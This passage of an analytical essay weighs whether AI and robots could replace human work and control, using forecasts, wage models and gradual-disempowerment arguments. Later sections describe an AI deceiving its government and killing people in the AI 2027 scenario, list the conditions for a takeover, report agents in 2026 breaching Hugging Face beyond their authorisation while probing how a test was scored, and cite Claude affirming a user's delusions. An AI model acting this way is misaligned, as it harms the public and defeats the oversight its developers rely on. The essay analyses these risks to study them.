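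Galileo's summary of the debate also shows that people had very different reasons for voting no. Huichan Zhao of Tsinghua University said that humanoids cost too much and wear out too soon, problems that would matter just as much in a world without people. Yi Guo of the Stevens Institute of Technology said that robots would lack the creativity and empathy for jobs such as cooking and caring for frail people. She may be right, but machines on their own would not need to do those jobs. Since the motion was only about humanoids, someone who expected wheeled robots and fixed arms to do most of the world's work could also have voted no.

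Ken Goldberg's own forecast is easier to compare with Cotra's. He told 김 (2026), in *켄 골드버그 "로봇·인간은 상보적 관계…노동의 대체 아닌 협력의 시작"*, that robots were unlikely to displace workers on a large scale within ten years, and that they were still many years from doing most of the work of electricians, mechanics and plumbers. If those trades still need people in 2036, machines will not be self-sufficient by then. Goldberg, who co-founded two robotics companies, does expect rapid growth in logistics within five to ten years.

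AGI forecasts are even less comparable, because many of them cover only work that someone could do at a computer. The forecasting site Metaculus runs two well-known questions about AGI. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a system to hold a convincing conversation, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old video game, none of which involves a robot. The other adds several harder tests, including assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, and forecasters expect AI to pass them several years later. Even the model car task requires only a short period of careful handwork, and people would still be making the robot, the kit and the electricity.

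### How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

Moravec was more careful, but he still expected too much too soon. He predicted in Scientific American in 1999 that by 2010 robots the size of people would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners were common by then, but they were small discs that could only vacuum. He expected robots with human-level intelligence by 2040, which is between Cotra's forecast and Lee's.

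Driverless cars came closer to success, but still took much longer than many people expected. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. According to Lee, the software of Waymo, Google's sister company, could handle 99 percent of situations a decade ago, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. That improvement means making one hundredth as many mistakes, and the mistakes that remain tend to come from rare events with little data to learn from. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but Lee expects that most taxis won't be driverless for years.

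People have also been too pessimistic, especially about abstract tasks. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later.

Some engineering predictions have proved correct too. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that rockets burning liquid fuel could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make a point. Tsiolkovsky's calculation showed that space travel was possible, but not when it would happen, and the calculations of how fast robots could multiply have the same limit.

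This record supports Lee's view on timing, since self-sufficiency depends on making machines physically reliable, the difficulty that forecasters have most often underestimated. It is weaker evidence for a delay of fifty years, because machines can now learn many tasks from one set of data, and none could when Simon and Moravec were writing.

### Would people adopt the machines slowly?

Even once AI and robots can do all the necessary work, people might take a long time to let them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case about AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and the slow process of changing how organisations work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to rearrange buildings designed around a central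 steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry sells few heavily regulated products directly to the public, and its managers like new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier moved too slowly, they could buy it or do the work themselves. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the industry by the time fully capable ones arrive, so the new systems could replace the old ones.

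Her reply is convincing for software and chip design, but much less so for power grids, ports and mines, where equipment lasts for decades, accidents kill people, and governments and unions have a say. Machines would be self-sufficient only when the slowest of these industries no longer needed people, however quickly the others automated. AI could shorten the delay by doing the engineering that made electrification so slow, but governments would still have to issue mining permits.

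Companies may also have little reason to automate work completely. Lee expects them to automate 95 to 99 percent of a task with specialised robots and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. Cotra expects competition to push them to automate the rest too, since a production line without people could grow faster. Each could be right about different industries, but even a few mines that kept their human mechanics to save money would leave the machines dependent on people.

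## Would people still have paid work?

Mines that kept their human mechanics would still pay some people a wage. But about four billion people work today, and robots could take most of those jobs long before they could do all of them. Economists are better placed than roboticists to judge whether the people who lost their jobs could find other work that paid enough to live on.

### Why earlier machines raised wages

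For two centuries, most machines made workers more valuable because they did only part of a job. Wassily Leontief, the economist behind Binder's input-output method, explained this in a 1983 chapter reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). Engines replaced muscle, but people still had to control them, which took more skill as the engines grew more powerful and intricate. Employers competed for skilled workers, so wages rose. Workers took part of the gain as free time. The average work week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, as Leontief noted in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979).

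If a machine takes over half of a baker's tasks, the baker can spend all day on the other half and bake twice as much bread. Bread then gets cheaper, so people buy more of it and have money left for other things, which other workers make. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

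The tractor fits this pattern. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), tractors were saving American farms at least 3.44 billion hours of labour a year by 1960, the work of about 1.7 million people. Many of the people who left farming went to work in factories and services. White estimates in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that the country would have been almost 10 percent poorer in 1955 without the tractor.

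The pattern depends on people having something left to do. If a machine can do all of the baker's tasks, none are left for the baker. And if AI and robots can learn each new task as easily as a person can, new kinds of work may not go to people either.

Leontief gave the example of the telephone exchange. In about 1950, a million long-distance calls required several thousand operators, but by 1979 they required only a few dozen. Calls per operator rose the whole time and would be highest when only one operator was left, so rising output per worker doesn't show that a job is safe.

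### Leontief's horses

Leontief thought computers would do to mental work what engines had done to physical work, and that workers might then lose their jobs as horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of American horses and mules at first rose, growing sixfold between 1840 and 1900 even as railways replaced stagecoaches. Olmstead and Rhode report that the number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 fewer than 3 million were left, alongside more than 4.5 million tractors.

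Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules because the first ones could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor still kept horses or mules. Better tractors then took over the remaining tasks. People may likewise work beside robots for many years and still lose their jobs in the end.

Accepting lower pay would only delay the loss of paid work. Leontief compared wage cuts to smaller rations of oats, which might have kept some horses at work a little longer. But tractors kept improving, and rations could not fall below what a horse needs to survive.

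The obvious objection is that people, unlike horses, own property and can vote. Leontief himself had raised the most important difference, the vote. In 1979 he wrote that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote, and in 1983 he joked that horses with votes would have got a very different deal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make the same objection and add that people can also revolt, but they think Leontief missed such differences.

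The objection is right about welfare but does not show that people would keep their jobs. Someone with shares or a government payment can live well without work. Property protects only those who have it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite estimates that the poorest half of a population rarely owns much more than 5 percent of the total wealth, and that the richest 1 percent of people held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. People without property would depend on their votes, which might count for less once governments no longer needed their work.

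### How a robot caps a wage

An employer who can use a robot has little reason to pay a person more than the robot would cost for the same work:

highest wage = cost of a robot per hour × hours the robot takes to do an hour of human work

Adam Dorr of RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts how new technologies replace old ones, gives an example in *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics*. His robot costs $10,000 over its lifetime and works 22 hours a day for five years:

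$10,000 ÷ (22 × 365 × 5) = about 25 cents an hour

If that robot worked as fast as a person, nobody could earn more than 25 cents an hour doing the same job, unless the customer wanted a human. Dorr expects machines to do almost everything better and more cheaply than people by 2045. He welcomes this because he thinks everyone could then retire in luxury.

The $10,000 is an assumption by Dorr, an advocate, and it has to cover repairs and electricity as well as the robot itself. No one has achieved that price for a robot that can do a worker's job. Even Unitree's child-sized G1 sells for around $13,500, according to Binder.

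Less generous assumptions give a higher cap. Suppose a robot costs $24,000, roughly the average for humanoids in 2025, and lasts three years at 16 hours a day. That comes to $1.37 an hour. Adding the same amount for repairs and 15 cents for electricity brings the total to about $2.90. If the robot took twice as long as a person to do the same work, the cap would be $5.80. An American manual worker on $40,000 a year earns about $20 an hour, so the robot would still be far cheaper, although it would cost more than workers in many poor countries.

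Dorr's conclusion therefore depends much less on the price of the robot than on whether it can do the job, and most of today's humanoids can't. The cap also depends on what a robot costs to hire, and while robots are scarce, their owners can charge far more than it costs to make and run them.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. It holds that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing whatever they are least bad at. Suppose a robot and a person can each do two jobs:

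| | Circuit boards per hour | Rooms cleaned per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The robot is better at both cleaning rooms and making circuit boards. But it could make five boards in the time it takes to clean one room, whereas the person could make only half a board in the time they take to clean one. People should therefore clean rooms while robots make boards.

While robots are scarce, people can earn very good pay even for work that robots do faster. Suppose a robot earns $100 an hour making boards that sell for $5 each. Having it spend a quarter of an hour cleaning a room costs $25 in lost board sales. If customers will pay that much per room, a person who cleans two rooms an hour can earn up to $50 an hour.

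Now suppose factories make so many robots that hiring one costs $2 an hour. A robot can clean a room for 50 cents, so a person can earn at most $1 an hour cleaning. People should still choose cleaning over making boards, which now sell for 10 cents each and would earn them only 10 cents an hour. Their comparative advantage is still in cleaning, but ten hours of it earns at most $10, which is not enough to live on if food and rent cost $30 a day.

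Falling prices would make up for some of this. An hour of cleaning still buys ten circuit boards, and if food and rent had fallen in price as much as circuit boards, the cleaner would be no worse off. The danger comes from things that robots use but cannot easily make more of, above all land. In the early twentieth century, a farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and farmers found better uses for those acres once they had tractors. People need land for food and housing, and they might have to compete for it with solar farms, mines and data centres.

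*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of this happening at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses about wages, not people's total income.

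### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, models what could happen if AGI could do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough compute. Restrepo defines compute as computing power and, for physical jobs, the energy to go with it. He assumes that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and feeding people. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, with or without people's help. If a bottleneck job required people, their limited numbers would hold back an ever larger economy, and automating the job would become worth almost any price. But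 automating some supplementary work may never be worth the compute, so people could keep those jobs.

In both kinds of work, the cost of having AI do the same job limits the wage:

highest wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute the job takes

If an AI needs 100 units of compute to do an hour of bookkeeping, and each unit is worth 20 cents in other uses, a human bookkeeper can earn at most $20 an hour. That limit stays the same while the economy grows, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

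It could take a while to get there. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and the world's computers at about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On those figures, compute would have to double 15 to 22 times to match four billion workers. Labour's share could then be at most half, and ten more doublings would lower that maximum to about 0.1 percent. The estimate is very rough, because an AI might need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job.

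Even a tiny share of a vast economy can be a good income. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI. Some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before, so in a competitive market the AI economy has to pay workers as a group at least that much.

This argument fails if the zone needs land or minerals that the AI economy also wants. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy. He also points out that people own the land, and that total income from wages and land would still rise. But tenants would benefit little if most of the gain went to their landlords.

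*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy in which a resource in fixed supply accounts for 10 percent of production. Wages peaked after about ten years and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even though machines never took over every task. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, adds that he compares full automation with none. Today's workers already have some automation and might lose from more. The reply cites evidence that wages have fallen where machines took over the most expert part of a job.

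Pay could also change suddenly. If compute is scarce, AI takes over gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If compute is plentiful and the hard part is working out how to automate a task, the last people able to do an essential job can earn a large premium, which disappears when AI learns to do it. Binder expects investors to compete for workers to build the first automated plants, so a robot boom might begin by adding factory jobs.

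All of this changes if machines never master some essential physical task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour then keeps a fixed share of income under one standard description of the economy. If labour's share fell from today's 60 percent to 20 percent while output grew tenfold, total wages would still more than triple. For most workers, how hard it is to build a good robot hand may therefore matter more than anything else in these models.

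### Work that people want people to do

Many customers might keep paying people to do work that machines could do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to expect human labour to last. People go to plays and matches to see what other people can do, and regulars at a bar come partly for the company. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, this "relational sector" is the first candidate for what will still be scarce.

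Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute could hardly replace athletes, since spectators pay to see another human being struggle. Both are probably right about their own examples, because patients mostly want to get well and sports fans want to watch people.

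It is harder to say how many jobs this would support. Dorr points out that the top few dozen chess players earn more now than before computers could beat them, but that chess never gave tens of millions of people a living. Horses made a similarly limited comeback. The United States had 5.3 million horses, mules and other equines in 1999, almost all kept for recreation, but that was only a fifth of the number on farms in 1918.

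Services from other people could support many workers even if they made up a small share of spending. Suppose output grew tenfold and people spent 5 percent of all income on these services. That 5 percent would equal half of today's output, not far below the 60 percent that American workers now receive. The services would also become expensive compared with manufactured goods, as Binder expects, because an hour of babysitting would still take an hour.

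Much of that money would have to come from people who own machines and want to spend it on human company. If they preferred to buy more machines, or if only the most gifted performers found an audience, most people would get very little of it.

### People as customers

Businesses' need for customers is a weak reason to hope that they will keep employing people. A company that paid someone $40,000 a year just to keep them as a customer would lose money, because they would spend only a small part of it on that company's products. Companies as a group might benefit from keeping wages up, but each would rather leave that to the others.

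A government could give people money so that they could keep buying things, but they would still have no jobs. Wealthy owners, governments and factories could also replace them as buyers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that even unlimited demand for transport would have done little for horses.

The argument is stronger if AI systems remain tools with no wants of their own, because production would then have no purpose unless somebody wanted the results. Some people would therefore be necessary, but they could be a small number of owners who would not have to work.

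### Evidence from factories and offices

The best-known study of robots and jobs is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They compared 722 areas of the United States within which people live and commute, looking at whether jobs and wages changed differently where industries adopted more robots between 1990 and 2007. A local slump could affect both jobs and robot purchases, so they predicted each area's robot use from its earlier mix of industries and how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42 percent.

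This is good evidence that robots can harm workers even when the country as a whole becomes richer. But these robots did a narrow range of factory tasks, and people who lost their jobs could still look for work in shops, offices or hospitals. The study cannot show what would happen if robots were used in those places too.

Evidence on AI comes mainly from office work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from the payroll company ADP to study workers of different ages. They found that, since generative AI came into wide use, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs.

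A relative fall of 13 percent would appear if exposed jobs stayed level while the others grew by about 15 percent, so it does not mean that 13 percent of these workers lost their jobs. Employers can also cut jobs for beginners just by hiring fewer of them. Higher interest rates or a slump in the technology industry might explain part of the fall. The study measures the effect of software that still needs experienced people to direct it, in an economy where most physical work is open to anyone who can do it.

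People may long continue to do some tasks that AI can do, because automating them costs too much. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as visually inspecting products. The study estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. It covered systems built for one task at a time, so a general-purpose AI that needed little setup could change the result.

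A lasting fall in labour's share of national income to well below 60 percent, across both manual and office work, would be much stronger evidence of full replacement than a shortage of jobs for young programmers. This is because, in Restrepo's model, labour's share eventually falls whichever jobs are automated first.

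## How could people lose control as well as work?

People without wages can live well on dividends or government payments, but only while whoever runs companies and governments keeps paying them. People could lose control of these institutions gradually, by handing decisions to machines that make them better or more cheaply, or an AI system could seize control, perhaps with the help of a few people.

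*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of loss of control that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by weakening their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised even if they were content and no machine ever gave them an order.

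### Six claims about a gradual handover

Kulveit and colleagues defend their hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which nobody plans a takeover, with a chain of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
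3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of the systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse. A rich industry, for example, can use its money to get favourable laws.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

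The argument depends mostly on the claim that people lose influence as these systems need them less. Suppose a bank uses AI to approve loans and has staff review each decision. If the reviews are slow and the staff's corrections usually lose money, a rival without reviewers can offer cheaper loans, so the bank drops the reviews. People then lose their say in who can borrow, even though nobody decided that they should.

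Slave plantations weaken the claim, because their economies depended entirely on people's work without serving those people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that past societies did terrible things, but they think the need for people limited the harm, since a society that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. That limit sometimes protected people very little. An economy's need for workers seems to protect them mainly when they can refuse to work, so the freedom to organise may matter as much as the work itself.

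### How one failure could spread

Voters could demand regulation if companies stopped serving people, and journalists could expose governments that stopped listening. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why these checks might fail together.

Economic influence can protect people or harm them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway government policy and public attitudes. An AI industry that earned most of a country's income could do the same with far more money.

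A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If people lose their wages, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government, which could threaten to stop the payments. If the government protected them from manipulative AI media, it would gain power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct power would guard against the government abusing these powers, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate voters.

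Every part of society would face pressure to use AI. Companies want cheaper labor, governments want to keep up with rival states, and lonely people want a patient companion.

However, living on public money does not by itself make people powerless. Pensioners in many democracies rely on it and do no paid work, yet politicians court them because so many vote. They are safer than a jobless majority would be, because workers expect to become pensioners and so have a reason to defend pensions. Still, votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, as long as elections decide who governs.

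### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues contrast relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose influence, with absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Suppose output grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. They could buy twice as much as before (10 × 1/5 = 2), and most would feel better off. But whoever controls the rest could outbid them for things that are hard to make more of, such as land. If people's share fell further, to a fiftieth, they would have a fifth of what they started with (10 × 1/50 = 0.2), and many would be destitute. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute if the same trend continues.

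Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists use modern tools to reach wider audiences, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. In government, crime might fall, public services might improve and elections might continue as usual, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. At the extreme of absolute disempowerment, people could not understand the law without a machine's help, and the state would treat their involvement as a security risk.

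Owning property might not be enough to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, though, so their history is a better warning about losing relative power than about becoming poor.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose separately assessing how much influence people have and how likely they are to lose it for good. People under a shaky dictatorship might have very little influence but a good chance of getting it back. People in a prosperous democracy that was steadily handing its army and civil service to machines might be in the opposite position.

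### Governments that need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Governments need money and force, and most have had to get both from their own people. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to invest in people or listen to them.

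Soldiers and police officers restrain a government because they can overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse a particular order. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government that used machines for its surveillance and fighting would not have to worry about such refusals unless the machines could also refuse.

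Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument but expects a small human elite to end up in charge. He thinks European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely because they feared riots and strikes, which could stop their factories. AI and robots would remove the need for workers and much of the danger of revolt. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, but the owner of a robot factory might need nobody. Such an elite would have no material reason to pay for a universal basic income.

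Carvalho also describes how the owners might escape taxation. A family that owns a car factory sells cars, spends the profits on food and staff, and pays tax along the way. If it used the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its houses, it might sell nothing, leaving no transactions to tax. The government could then be too poor to help its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that a government could be rich enough to ignore its citizens. A government could still tax the family's land or robots if it was strong enough to collect. Carvalho calls the whole scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

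Countries with a lot of oil are a partial test of these arguments, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing people much. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states" that found that citizens who pay little tax are less involved in politics and that rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Saudi Arabia, for example, does not tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national parliament. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic.

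Democratic oil states fit this pattern less well. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. It saves much of its oil money in a national fund and taxes its people heavily, so its government never stopped needing taxpayers. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for four decades before it slid into authoritarian rule. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over a much longer period than Ross had, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Most likely, oil money helps autocrats stay in power but seldom brings down a well-established democracy by itself.

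In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work. The citizens live well even though their rulers hardly need their labour, which counts against Carvalho's prediction that elites would abandon people they no longer needed. The foreign workers are essential as a group, but they cannot vote, and an employer can easily replace anyone who complains. Doing necessary work evidently gives people little power if they are easy to replace.

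Yet every oil state still needs people to enforce its orders. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy, so a government can do without soldiers and still heed its voters, but it kept a human police force. The evidence for the tax argument is mixed, and the soldier argument, which is more worrying, remains untested because no country has ever been able to replace its soldiers, police and officials with machines.

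### Do people already defer to AI?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to believe something false, make a value judgment that is not really their own, or act against their values.

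A transcript rarely shows whether a user has been disempowered, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076 percent, about 1 in 1,300 |
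| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048 percent, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018 percent, about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8 percent |
| The same, in conversations about software development | below 1 percent |

In the worst cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting them, or wrote messages to a partner that the user sent and then regretted. Such cases are rare, but if 0.076 percent of 100 million daily conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, that would be 76,000 conversations a day.

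The figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who later regretted following Claude's advice, and so their rates for actual harm are probably too low.

They also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed. Users were more likely than average to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential. They were less likely to approve when there were signs that they had acted against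 their values, perhaps because many of them already regretted it.

None of this shows that whole societies are losing control. Someone who takes bad relationship advice from a chatbot can still vote, own property and go on strike. The study could also miss the handover that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a manager who let AI run a department and was happy with the results might not count as disempowered. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between such a handover and the disempowerment they studied. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, important work may come to reflect human values less. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

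The study is not independent evidence for gradual disempowerment either, since two of its four authors helped write the paper that proposed the idea. The other two were at Anthropic when they wrote the study. It is most useful as evidence that people can like giving up their judgment, at least in the short term. If a society handed over control because people liked the results, they would have little reason to stop.

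### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose control treat them as onlookers, with each change reinforcing the next and nobody pushing back. Jedlička expects people who lose their jobs or independence to organise against those who make their living from AI. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Today's displaced workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

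Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls AI companies, so the three could end up with very different relationships between people and machines. The expectation of powerful AI might even change events before the AI exists. If enough people thought it was about to arrive, they might force governments to slow or stop it. Jedlička calls this kind of change a "social singularity".

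The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but mostly to explain how AI-powered security forces could prevent it. They say much less about the years before such forces exist, when people can still strike and vote. People therefore seem unlikely to lose power steadily and without resistance.

But people who resist do not always win. Jedlička himself says that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then it might be too late, because people would be rebelling against a government that no longer needed them as workers or soldiers. His critique undermines the assumption that people would let the process get that far, but it does not refute the claim that they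 lose bargaining power as machines replace them.

The differences between countries might not last, either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back could fall behind those that do not. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3 percent a year takes roughly 30 years to double. But a larger economy is not necessarily more advanced. India's is about twice the size of South Korea's, and India is not 30 years ahead. The comparison makes more sense if the extra growth comes from better technology, as it would in an industrial explosion.

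### How AI could seize control

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe a sudden takeover in AI 2027, a scenario they published in April 2025. They tried to predict events accurately, but they call it one of many possible futures and wrote two endings.

In the "race" ending, the United States comes to rely on a superhuman AI that is deceiving it. The AI helps spread its own use through government and industry, which is easy because people already want it, and its opponents lose credibility. The government then has the AI rapidly build up industry and robots. In mid-2030, once there are enough robots, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and keeps building. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects under outside oversight, and people stay in control.

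An AI that killed everyone before machines were self-sufficient would also destroy itself. How soon it could kill everyone and survive therefore depends largely on the number of capable robots. Robots could also fight, and factories could replace the ones people destroyed.

Mid-2030 looks very early for this. In Binder's model, robots take about four years after AGI arrives to pass 20 million, even with perfect planning. If humanoid shipments kept quadrupling every year from roughly 55,000 in 2026, makers would have shipped nearly five million by the end of 2029. But few industries grow that fast for long, and most of today's humanoids could not keep a power station running.

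A takeover like this would succeed only if all of the following were true:

1. Developers build an AI that can outplan governments and companies.
2. The AI has aims that conflict with people's, and its developers fail to notice or correct them.
3. Its copies work together, and no rival AI or country is strong enough to stop them.
4. It gains control of enough robots, factories and weapons, probably because people put it in charge of them.
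5. The machines can keep themselves running, or the AI can make enough people work for it.
6. Nobody who could shut it down does so in time.

A group of people could use an obedient AI to seize power, even if the AI had no hostile aims of its own. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to develop AGI but win the race to build industry with it. If they did, their human rulers could command the largest robot army.

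### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.

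These incidents show that agents can break limits without being told to, and that large numbers of them can cooperate to do it. Developers may also be slow to notice. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents a week after it ended, and by then Hugging Face had already made it public.

The incidents do not show that the agents wanted power. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. They were being tested on their hacking skills, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how agents act when doing ordinary office work. They had no robots or factories, and OpenAI was able to contain them. The incidents make it more believable that an AI could pursue aims its developers did not intend, but they are very weak evidence that one could take over a country.

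### Speed, visibility and the chance of stopping it

A handover would happen as fast as companies and governments adopted AI, which could take decades. Some people expect it much sooner. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 40 percent chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to human extinction. This is a personal estimate, and the quoted passage includes no calculation. A takeover could be over within hours, but the build-up of robots before it would probably take years.

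People could see each step of a handover and still miss how much control they had lost in total. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go undetected until people have given up authority, and suggests tracking them over time. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

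A secret takeover would be hard to spot even though nobody could hide thousands of robot factories, because people would have built them on purpose and would see them as a success. In AI 2027, trust in the AI grows with every week that passes without a betrayal. A country heading for a takeover might therefore look just like one handing over control peacefully. Inspecting the factories would not reveal the difference, so people would have to find out what the AI was trying to do.

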